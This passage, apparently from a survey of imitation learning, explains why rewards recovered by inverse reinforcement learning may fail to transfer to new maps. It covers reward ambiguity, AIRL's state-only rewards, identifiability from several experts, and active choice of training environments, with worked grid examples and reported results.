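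This improves the reuse of demonstrations, but it would not let an agent transfer from map A to map B. ZALT's graph has links only for demonstrated moves, and nobody walked from a to b on map A. If a wall blocked an existing link, the graph would still contain that link.

### Where the gains level off

Covering many maps has the drawback of requiring many demonstrations. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 game levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) gives a figure of about 1,000 for the simpler MiniGrid tasks, and notes that training on more levels usually takes more practice. Both results come from reinforcement learning.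 In cloning, agents trained on the 100 mazes that Gavenski and Rodrigues used solved only about half of the new ones, even with the stronger network.

Each map may need only a few demonstrations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) used behavioural cloning to teach robots tasks such as pouring water and folding towels. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per training environment. After training in 32 environments, each with a different object, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. For two of the tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. But the new environments differed in lighting, backgrounds and clutter, and the robot did not have to find a route.

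Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, studied the same question on pavement robots. They cloned policies from recordings of people driving the robots over the internet, then tested them at four sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. They varied the number of training locations and the hours of data from each. Extra data from the same locations made almost no difference, and performance had already levelled off at two hours per location. Adding locations kept helping, with no sign of levelling off at 64. Each doubling of the number of locations cut failures by about 15%. At that rate, halving failures takes about 20 times as many locations.

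Suomela and colleagues' largest training set covered 153 locations, and the resulting policy needed 0.86 interventions per 100 metres at sites it had never seen. Adding 25 hours of recordings from each test site reduced this to 0.67. They describe the difference as small, but the local data also nearly doubled the average distance to the first failure, from 64 to 123 metres. Policies trained only on a test site's own recordings did worst, at 1.86 interventions per 100 metres. These policies tended to ignore the goal and repeat the route from training.

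Simulation can make expert demonstrations easier to collect, since a planner can produce them on any number of generated maps. *NavOL* (2026) does this and reports better results with ten training scenes than with one. *Image2Sim* (2026) increased its generated training data to 10 million samples and raised the success rate from 46.1% to 66.3%, with no sign of levelling off. Scenes, routes and instructions were added together, so the result doesn't show how much the new layouts contributed.

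Cheaper data does not remove the limit seen in the mazes. The pavement robots failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at a junction, even though their goals were only 30 to 90 metres apart. Suomela and colleagues expect longer routes with dead ends to be hard for policies like theirs, which have no map or memory.

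## The argument that rewards transfer, and the ambiguity of rewards

Training on more maps improves a copied policy, but slowly. IRL is meant to need fewer maps. If the agent could recover the reward from the recordings and read the walls off the new map, it could work out the new route itself, even if it had seen the expert on only one map.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument rests on four premises:

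1. A reward function, together with a known model of how the expert chooses, explains the expert's actions.
2. The demonstrations determine that reward closely enough.
3. The recovered reward is right for the states of the new map.
4. The agent can compute good behaviour on the new map from that reward.

The argument is strongest when the expert's goal does not depend on the layout. A taxi driver still earns fares the same way after a road closure, even though the available routes change. A reward can also be much more compact than a policy. In the grid, "1 for entering c" determines the best move in every cell for any arrangement of walls, whereas a policy has to change whenever the best route does. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call rewards "the most basic and complete representation of agent intention", which a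 new agent can optimise again in new surroundings.

All of this holds if the agent has the true reward. The difficulty is recovering that reward from recordings, which the first two premises address. Premise 3 concerns places the expert never visited, and premise 4 concerns planning. Either can fail even when the first two hold.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

The three standard models (optimal, Bayesian and maximum-entropy) all describe an expert who is close to optimal, but people depart from these models systematically. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL algorithms assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk. Behavioural research suggests that people are often sensitive to risk and that they discount hyperbolically, so a short delay disproportionately reduces a reward's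 value to them.

A wrong model of how the expert makes decisions leads the learner to put the expert's quirks into the reward. Suppose a traveller takes a direct train, although a route with changes would be slightly faster if no connection went wrong. Skalse and Abate use this case to motivate the maximum-entropy model, since someone who expects to make mistakes has good reason to avoid a plan that is sensitive to them. A learner that assumes the traveller never makes mistakes has to explain the choice in another way, such as by a strong dislike of changing trains. In a new city with easy connections, an agent with that reward would take a much longer route to avoid a change.

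Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors each model tolerates when the map stays the same. The optimal model tolerates none. The Bayesian model still leads to the correct best policies if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, which is a fairly generous condition. But if the recovered reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the Bayesian model tolerates only a wrong value for its constant, and the maximum-entropy model only a wrong η.

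None of the three models is robust to an error about the discount factor or the transition function that the expert plans with. For example, suppose that all six cells of the grid are open but the expert wrongly believes that b is blocked. It walks a–d–e–f–c, for a return of 0.729, instead of taking the shorter route through b, which would return 0.9. A learner that assumes the expert knows the map can explain the detour by a penalty for entering b of at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, so a penalty of 5 fits equally well. On map B, where the only route to c runs through b, an agent with a penalty of 5 would never go to c.

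Skalse and Abate prove that, under any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from completely different rewards. A tiny error in estimating the expert's policy could therefore make the inferred reward completely wrong. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the proof uses rewards very close to zero, for which the expert's choice of actions makes almost no difference, and they expect such rewards to be rare in practice.

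Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the model of the expert and the reward from the same recordings always admits degenerate solutions if the learner prefers the simplest combination of the two. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Premise 1 is therefore never quite true for human experts, and how much this matters depends on the size and kind of the error in the model.

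In most transfer experiments, the expert is a program trained on a known reward, so premise 1 is much closer to true, but premise 2 can still fail.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations under a stated model of the expert. Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell, who formally introduced the IRL problem in 2000, recognised that this set usually has many members.

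How many rewards fit a recording depends on how we assume the expert chooses moves. If the learner assumes only that the expert is optimal, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any recording, because every move is then as good as every other. We can exclude this reward by assuming that the expert sometimes takes each of the best moves and never takes any other. Even then, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that we can give every state an arbitrary new value and choose rewards that make the same moves best.

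The Bayesian and maximum-entropy models get more out of the data, because the expert's action probabilities show how much better one move is than another. Unlimited recordings would give these probabilities exactly in every state the expert can reach. Skalse and Abate prove that two kinds of change to the reward, alone or combined, would still leave the probabilities the same, and that no other change would.

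The first is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under potential shaping, an agent receives γ times a state's potential on entering it and loses the full potential on leaving it one step later. Discounting multiplies the later loss by γ, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's choices cannot affect. (If the episode ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) Designers often use potential shaping deliberately, to give an agent hints that speed up learning without changing the best policy.

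The second is S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It changes the rewards for a move's different outcomes while keeping the average over those outcomes the same. If a move can have only one outcome, the reward for that outcome is fixed, and the reward for every impossible outcome can take any value. On map A, moving right from d always leads to e, so no recording from that map can determine the reward for moving right from d and staying in place.

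Neither change does any harm if the learner stays on map A, where it was trained. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order on a given map exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

### A reward for pushing against a wall

On a new map it matters a great deal. Give cell e a potential of 10 and every other cell a potential of 0, and suppose that IRL recovers this reward from map A:

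r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + 0.9 × Φ(next cell on map A) − Φ(s)

This list of numbers has no entry for the next cell on any other map. We assume, in IRL's favour, that the recovered reward equals the true one for cell b, where the expert could not go.

| Move | True reward | Recovered reward | Result on map A | Result on map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up from a | 0 | 0 | reaches d | reaches d |
| right from a | 0 | 0 | stays at a | reaches b |
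| right from d | 0 | 9 | reaches e | stays at d |
| right from e | 0 | −10 | reaches f | – |
| down from f | 1 | 1 | reaches c | reaches c |
| right from b | 1 | 1 | – | reaches c |

On map A, the expert's walk now earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 10 + 0.729 × 1 = 0.729, the same as before. Staying at e to keep the 9 is worse than moving on, because pushing against a wall there earns −1 a step, or −10 in total, while going on to f and then c is worth −9.1. The best policy is unchanged, and so are the action probabilities of a maximum-entropy expert, since all the Q-values in a cell shift by the same amount. Both rewards would fit any number of further recordings from map A equally well.

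On map B, e is a wall. An agent at d can push right at every step, staying at d and receiving 9 each time, which is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. Discounted one step back to a, this is worth 81, compared with 0.9 for walking to c. The agent therefore goes up to d and pushes against the wall forever, so its transfer loss is 0.9.

The agent behaves on map B exactly as the cloned policy did, but here the planner has made no mistake. It uses the correct position of every wall and finds the policy that earns the most under the reward it was given. The problem is that the reward itself depends on the old map. The 9 was part of the reward for stepping into e, given early and offset by a deduction on entering e. On map B the agent collects the 9 without ever entering e, so the deduction is never applied.

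A potential much smaller than 10 has the same effect. If e has potential φ, pushing gives a reward of 0.9φ per step and has a value of 8.1φ from a, which exceeds 0.9 when φ is more than one ninth. The true value of e on map A is 0.9, so a potential equal to even a modest fraction of that value would be enough.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give the general form of this failure in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for any map where each move has one outcome. The shaping is harmless if the agent recomputes it with the next cell it actually reaches. Pushing right from d on map B would then add 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping of this kind preserves the agent's preferences under every transition function. But a learner is not guaranteed to find that version, because S′-redistribution leaves the reward for "right from d, still at d" undetermined,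 so 0 and 9 fit equally well on map A.

### Why nobody can guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate prove this for any model of the expert under which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all three standard models. If two maps have the same states and actions but different transition functions, the feasible set from the first map contains rewards with different best policies on the second, even when the expert's policy on the first map is known perfectly.

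If the maps differ for even one move, we can change the reward in a way that averages to zero over that move's outcomes on the old map but not on the new one. The reward will still fit the demonstrations however large we make this change. If we make it large enough, it will outweigh everything else the agent could earn on the new map.

A second theorem shows that a small change of map does not guarantee a small error. It uses a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1, that measures how differently they rank policies on a given map. Whatever the expert does on the old map, the largest distance on the new map between two rewards in the feasible set is 1.

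Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where the walls play no part. The grid wraps around at the edges. During training the floor is slippery, so an agent that moves right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. On the new map the floor is dry, and every move goes where it should. Two rewards with the properties they describe are:

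| Where the step ends | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | −1 |
| up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| up or down | 0 | 0 |
| left | −1 | 1 |
| up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards give an average of 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left, and 0 for moving up or down, so an expert would behave the same under either. On the dry floor the diagonal steps never happen and the two rewards become opposites, so an agent maximising one moves right forever, while an agent maximising the other moves left.

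Changing the discount factor causes the same problem through potential shaping, because the shaping terms cancel only at the original discount factor. Under the wall-pushing reward, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to change the agent's behaviour, even on an unchanged map A. Pushing against a wall at e now carries a total penalty of 1 / 0.11 = 9.09, while leaving for f and c carries a penalty of 10 − 0.89 = 9.11, so the agent walks to e and stays there.

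These worst-case theorems establish that the feasible set always contains a bad reward, but not how often an algorithm picks one. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest that a learner that prefers simple or sparse rewards could do better if the true reward is also simple or sparse. Demonstrations from several maps can also rule out some of the candidates. The best-known reply restricts what the reward can depend on.

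### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds on GAIL, in which the agent learns to fool a second network, the discriminator. GAIL's discriminator is useless as a reward after training, because it ends up giving every move a probability of one half. AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form from which one can extract a reward:

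D(s, a) = exp F(s, a) / (exp F(s, a) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a move came from the expert, π is the agent's current policy and F is the function to be learned. The agent's reward in training is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to F(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second is the entropy bonus of the maximum-entropy model.

When the agent matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so F(s, a) must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the maximum-entropy model, this is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the soft value functions. It is a valid reward for the training map but transfers poorly to other maps, because it scores each action by how good it was for the expert on the training map.

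In the grid, using ordinary values for simplicity, the advantage on map A is 0 for each of the expert's four moves and negative for every other move. For example, pushing right from a has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729. When these advantages are used as rewards on map B, going up to d and then pushing right forever gives a total reward of 0. Stepping right to b gives a reward of −0.0729, so the agent does it only if the learned reward gives b a value above 0.081. The recordings don't determine b's value, because b was a wall on map A. If the reward at b is 0, the agent behaves just like the clone.

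To avoid this, AIRL splits F into two parts:

F(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward and depends only on the current state. The function h is meant to absorb any potential-based shaping. After training, the designer discards h and trains a new policy on the new map with g alone. Fu and colleagues show that if moves have fixed outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g becomes the true reward plus a constant and h becomes the value function plus a constant.

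They call a learned reward disentangled, for a given set of transition functions, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them. Their main theorem gives conditions for a reward that is disentangled under all transition functions:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the learned reward does too;
- the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy on the training map;
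- the training map links all states to one another.

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. They are also linked if both are linked to a third state.

The proof is short enough to follow in the grid. To fit the theorem, suppose that the agent stays at c for good and earns 1 there at every step, instead of ending the episode. If the true reward r and the learned reward r′ give the same policy on map A, their soft Q-values can differ only by some amount u(s) that doesn't depend on the action. The Bellman equation then requires, for every action in s:

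r′(s) = r(s) + γ × the average of u(s′) over the next states s′ − u(s)

The average of u(s′) is the only term in the equation that could vary with the action, so u must be the same at every cell the agent can reach from s in one step. From d on map A, the agent can reach a, d or e, so those three share one value of u. From f it can reach e, f or c, so f and c share that value too. With u equal everywhere, r′ is r plus a constant, and adding a constant at every step of an endless task doesn't change any decision.

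The wall-pushing reward fails the second condition because it gives 9 for moving right from d and 0 for moving up. A reward that depends only on the state would have to give 9 for both moves. An agent could then collect 9 per step by staying at d on map A as well, which is inconsistent with the expert's recordings.

Map A meets the linking condition only because an agent that walks into a wall stays put. By contrast, in an endless task on a chessboard where every move leads to a square of the other colour, the agent would collect a bonus on white squares every second step whatever it did. The bonus would therefore not affect the expert's choices, and the learner could not rule it out. If the new map has a wall to push against, the agent can stand on a white square and collect the bonus at every step.

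Linked states are also not enough when outcomes are random, because the equation determines only the average of u after each action. If all actions have the same random outcomes, the expert's choices give no information about the reward, even if all states are linked.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward disentangled for all transition functions must depend only on the state. This is too strong for rewards that may depend on the next state, because Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping with the actual next state also transfers to every map. But for rewards over states and actions alone, the converse explains why fixing map A's next cell stopped the reward from transferring.

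The two sets of theorems don't conflict, because Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, while AIRL assumes it depends only on the state. That assumption is reasonable when the goal is to reach a place, but wrong when the reward includes a toll on one road into a square or the energy a robot spends on a movement. Demonstrations from a single map may fit a state-only reward even when the true reward includes such terms.

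### The maze with the moved wall

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random decision problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one particular state gave a reward of 1. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and this reward led to optimal behaviour after they replaced the transition function. With a reward over states and actions, AIRL instead recovered a shaped advantage, which led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random under the new transition function. Rewards like the one in the wall-pushing example can therefore arise in practice, since a standard algorithm learned them without anyone choosing the potential.

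Their best-known test is closer to maps A and B. A point moves through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal behind a wall. The only way past the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. The researchers learned a reward in the first maze and used it to train a new policy in the second. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on actions led the agent along the old path, which was now blocked.

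A second task changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, learned to run forwards and then had to do so with two of its legs disabled and shrunk. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 because it could not move forwards.

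Qureshi and colleagues repeated both tests with their own method, EAIRL. They object that AIRL's restriction rules out the penalties for large movements that most robot tasks need. EAIRL therefore lets the reward depend on the action, but replaces AIRL's free function h with the agent's empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. It also uses empowerment to keep the policy from overfitting the demonstrations. The table gives average scores over five runs; higher is better.

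| Reward used for training after the change | Moved-wall maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| EAIRL, states and actions | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −19.28 | 46.1 |

The replication confirms the main result. Restricting AIRL's reward to states closed about four fifths of the gap to the true reward in the maze, but only a third on the ant. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement on the ant to the missing penalty for large forces, without which the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. That fits the theorem, whose first condition fails when the true reward includes a penalty for actions.

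EAIRL did better than state-only AIRL in both tasks, although its reward depends on actions. This is encouraging, but each task tested the reward under only one change. No theorem in the paper covers other changes, and empowerment depends on the transition function of the training environment.

In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) kept AIRL's discriminator but let the learner reuse stored moves from earlier versions of its policy, so that it needs much less practice in the environment. They report that the recovered reward also generalises to changed environments where earlier methods tend to fail.

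### Which training maps are good enough?

Several research groups got poor transfer from AIRL, and some blamed the linking condition. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider that condition too strict and too hard to check. They propose another one, again for rewards that depend only on the state. Let P be the table of probabilities that the expert goes from each state to each other state in one step, and let I be the identity matrix. As the discount factor approaches 1, they argue, the reward transfers exactly when

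rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

In words, the expert's movements must not split into separate regions that it never leaves.

They derive this by averaging the above equation for r′ over the expert's actions. But AIRL's proof relies on the equation holding for every action separately, which the average does not require. The chessboard example shows that the rank condition is not sufficient. An expert that can get from any square to any other satisfies the condition, yet a bonus on white squares still fits its behaviour and can still ruin transfer.

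Zhang and colleagues argue that large environments almost always satisfy their condition. They model an unknown P by drawing each row at random from all possible probability distributions, and prove that such a matrix has the required rank with high probability as the number of states grows. But this matrix lets the agent jump from any state to any other in a single step, while on a real map it can reach only a few neighbouring cells. Their extension to obstacles covers cases where a small number of rows are affected, and their maze simulations matched the theory less well as the barriers grew wider.

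Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They compare two reinforcement learning algorithms inside AIRL, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and conclude that the choice of algorithm is usually what causes the failure. PPO learns only from moves its current policy has just made. SAC also reuses older moves, so it needs less practice, but its updates are noisier when the old and new policies differ. They recommend using PPO while learning the reward, when accuracy matters most, and then SAC to train on the new map.

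They tested this on the moved-wall maze and on two harder transfers, from a single-wall maze and from a two-wall maze, into a maze with several walls. In all three, averaged over five runs, the combination came close to an agent trained with SAC on the true reward and did better than OPIRL and a cloned policy. When SAC also learned the reward, transfer was poor. All of these versions of AIRL aimed for the same kind of state-only reward from the same mazes, so training may fail to find a reward even when the demonstrations could in principle determine it.

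## Reducing the ambiguity: several maps, or a choice among rewards

AIRL makes the reward less ambiguous by assuming that it depends only on the state. A designer who cannot make that assumption can instead record the expert on more than one map, or accept that many rewards fit the expert's behaviour and look for a policy that does reasonably well across them.

### What a second map adds

No number of recordings from map A can rule out the wall-pushing reward, which gives 9 for moving right from d, but a single recorded walk on map B can. An expert with that reward would go up to d on map B and push against the wall, but the real expert walks a–b–c.

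How much the walk rules out depends on how the learner models the expert. If the learner assumes only that the expert is optimal, the walk excludes only potentials above one ninth for cell e, since above that value an optimal expert would push. A maximum-entropy expert reveals more because it sometimes strays to d. On map B, moving up, left or right from d leaves it at d, so it would prefer one of these moves only if that move gave more reward. It makes all three equally often, so moving right gives no extra reward, which excludes every potential for e except 0.

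On map A the same move leads to e, so its frequency depends on both the reward for the move and the value of e. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL. Here the second map separates them, because the same move is followed by different future rewards.

Some changes to the reward would leave a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour on a given map exactly the same, so recordings from that map cannot rule them out. Moving a wall alters which changes have this property. Recordings from several maps therefore leave only the changes that would not affect the expert's behaviour on any of them.

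Maps A and B do have some in common. Give d, e and f a potential of 1 and the other cells 0:

| Move | True reward | Top-row reward |
|---|---|---|
| up from a | 0 | 0.9 |
| down from d | 0 | −1 |
| down from f | 1 | 0 |
| any other move from d, e or f | 0 | −0.1 |
| right from b | 1 | 1 |
| any other move from a or b | 0 | 0 |

The expert's walk on map A earns 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.729, as it should, and the walk on map B still earns 0.9. No further recordings from either map would show that this reward is wrong.

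Now suppose that all six cells are open. An agent with the top-row reward collects 0.9 for going up to d, moves right to e, down to b and left to a, then repeats the loop. Each lap earns 0.729, and endless laps are worth about 2.12, compared with 0.9 for walking to c, so the agent circles forever and its transfer loss is 0.9. On map A, moving down from e meant bumping into a wall, so the table's penalty for that move is only 0.1 instead of the full 1 for leaving the top row.

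Recordings from the open map would also rule out this reward, but not a potential on f alone. The moves into and out of f lead to the same cells on map A and on the open map, and the expert never reaches f on map B.

### When two maps are enough

Cao and colleagues show that every reward consistent with a maximum-entropy expert on one map has the form

r(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the average of v(s′) over the next states s′

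Here v can be any function of the state, and it is always the soft value function for the resulting reward. With six open cells and four moves, the reward has 24 unknowns. The expert's policy gives only three independent probabilities per cell, or 18 in all. That leaves six free numbers, which matches the one value of v for each cell.

If a second expert has the same reward on a different map, the formula must give the same reward on both maps for every state and action. That gives 24 equations for 12 unknowns, the values of v on the two maps. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change any decision. Cao and colleagues call two maps value-distinguishing if no other degree of freedom remains, and prove that the experts' policies then determine the reward up to a constant.

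They don't give a practical way to check this. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns it into a calculation. Put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank

2 × number of states − 1

which is 11 for six cells. With three maps, the 2 becomes a 3.

The paper tested the condition on a grid of 100 cells where a move led to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The condition held, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. Two experts can even share a map if they discount the future differently. When every move has one outcome, the requirement is the linking condition from AIRL's theorem. Two experts with known, different discount factors on map A would therefore determine the reward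 for the cells they visit, even if the reward did not depend only on the state.

These results assume that the experts are maximum-entropy and share the same reward, that η and each map's transition function are known, and that each policy is known exactly in every state. The last assumption fails on maps A and B, where some states are walls that no agent can occupy.

No number of experts can determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, changes on its own. A bonus for sunny days arrives whatever the agent does, so it never affects the agent's choices, and not knowing about it may do no harm. The paper therefore gives a weaker condition for transfer, which doesn't require determining the reward. Every reward that fits two maps leads to the best policy on a third exactly when an expert's policy on the third map would add no information. Maps A and B fail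 this test for the open map, because an expert there would have revealed the top-row reward.

To illustrate the weaker condition, the researchers made the wind direction part of the state in a grid with 400 states. Each expert faced different odds for the wind, and experts beyond the fourth added no further information. The experts still did not determine the reward, but planning with the recovered reward gave the best policy under a new wind distribution.

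### When the maps are too alike

The rank condition either holds or fails, which makes it fragile. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case where this prevents transfer.

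Their example has two states and two actions, and the expert earns 1 for each step it spends in the second state. On the first map, every move leads to the first state with probability 0.75. On the second map, that probability is 0.25 for every move except one, where it is slightly higher, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But the expert's actions hardly matter on either map, so it behaves almost at random, and the opposite of the true reward fits its behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. On a third map, where actions do control the state, planning with the opposite reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 10.

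Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The changes hidden on a map form a flat space, like a plane through the origin but with more dimensions. Any two of these spaces share the direction "add a constant", so the first principal angle between them is always zero. The second principal angle measures how close they come to sharing another direction. The rank condition fails if this angle is zero. If it is small but not zero, some change is hidden on one map and nearly hidden on the other, and detecting it would take a very large number of recordings.

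Suppose that under the learned reward each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε. Then, on any map with the same states and actions:

transfer loss ≤ C × ε / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second principal angle between the two training maps. At 10 degrees the bound is about 66 times as large as at 90 degrees. The theorem covers maximum-entropy experts and some similar models, and requires that every policy visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, for example because episodes can start anywhere.

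The constant C is very large. For maximum-entropy experts, it includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is about 17 million for four actions and γ = 0.9. The formula is therefore useful for comparing pairs of maps but not for predicting a loss. In the experiments, two experts crossed a windy grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

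A reward learned from a single expert on one map can also be proved to transfer approximately to another map if the largest principal angle between the maps is small. This helps with gradual changes, such as a slightly more slippery floor, but a moved wall sends some moves to a different cell with certainty. For maps A and B, the general estimate gives an upper limit above 15 for the sine of the angle. Since a sine is never more than 1, this limit doesn't show whether the angle is small.

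### Letting the learner choose the maps

If some maps reveal much more about the reward than others, it makes sense to choose where to record the expert. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that can set up any transition function over a fixed set of states and actions. This learner can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. The paper also shows that when the learner must pick from a fixed list of environments, always choosing the most informative one next is close to the best strategy.

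Later work calls this environment design. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose the environment where they expect the current reward estimate to perform worst. As Villin and colleagues describe it, this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random choice did, but without a guarantee. Their own method, active IRL, comes with one. It starts with a list of available maps and works as follows:

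1. In a warm-up phase, record the expert on each map in turn and fit one reward to all the recordings.
2. For every map on the list, estimate how strongly the best policy there depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Record the expert on the map where this dependence is strongest, fit the reward again and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the curvature of the optimal value with respect to the reward weights. Where the curvature is high, a small change in the weights noticeably changes the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to determine those weights. Where the curvature is zero, the change does not show in the expert's behaviour.

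The guarantee covers every map with the same states and actions, including maps that are not on the list. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

transfer loss ≤ d⋆ × d / N + g × B²

N is the number of demonstrations, and d is the number of independent directions of the reward that at least one listed map can reveal. The factor d⋆ allows for noise in the recordings, and B is the maximum size of the reward weights. The number g measures how much an expert on the new map would reveal about directions hidden on every listed map.

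The first term shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the list. By contrast, a learner that cycles through 100 maps uses most of its recordings on redundant maps if only a few are informative. The second term is a bias that remains however many demonstrations are recorded on the listed maps, so reducing it requires a better list. For example, if the list contains only maps A and B and the new map is the open one, the doubt about the top-row reward is part of this term.

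The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known η. If the expert departs slightly from this model, the bound grows in proportion to the expert's shortfall. The theorem also assumes a warm-up long enough to make the estimates in step 2 reliable. The amount of information required grows with the fourth power of the episode length, and calculating the required warm-up exactly would mean already knowing the reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up, and also tried leaving it out.

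### A hundred mazes, a third of them unsolvable

The maze test used seven-by-seven grids (49 states), with 100 mazes on each list. The agent started at the upper left and could earn a different reward by waiting at each of three goals. Within a list, the goals and rewards stayed the same and only the walls differed. The researchers measured the transfer loss on the worst of the 100 mazes.

Active choice performed best without a warm-up, a version the theorem doesn't cover. It needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than cycling, so the benefit came from adapting to what the expert had already shown.

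The score comes from the 100 mazes on the list, so it is weaker evidence about new layouts than a score from a separate test set would be. It is still some evidence, because after 20 demonstrations the learner had seen the expert in at most 20 of those mazes, and the reward had to work in at least 80 without a demonstration.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, and the active learner often chose these. In an open but unsolvable maze, a maximum-entropy expert has nothing to gain and moves completely at random. If one cell had even a slightly higher reward than another, the expert would favour it, so random movement shows that all reachable cells have the same reward.

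In the six-cell grid, recordings from map A, map B and the open map all leave room for a potential on f, which would add a bonus for moving right from e. A map with walls at b and f rules out that potential, even though it confines the expert to a, d and e and makes the goal unreachable. An expert with the bonus would stand at e and push right against the wall, but the real expert pushes right no more often than up or down.

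### Transfer outside the training set

To test the methods on unseen dynamics, Villin and colleagues used random decision problems with 20 states and five actions instead of mazes. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a training set of ten problems where every move had one fixed outcome. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new problems with the same reward but random outcomes. The table gives each method's transfer loss on the worst of the 1,000, multiplied by 100.

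All pairs of problems in a "uniformly diverse" training set differ by similar amounts, whereas an "arbitrarily diverse" set includes some problems that are near-duplicates for learning the reward and others that are unlike the rest.

| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRL, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active IRL with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
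| IRL, cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME (one policy copied from several problems) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one problem | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one problem | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one problem | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, learning a reward from several problems cut the loss to about a fifth of cloning's, and the method of choosing among them made little difference. Even RIME, which copies behaviour but does so across varied dynamics, came fairly close to that result.

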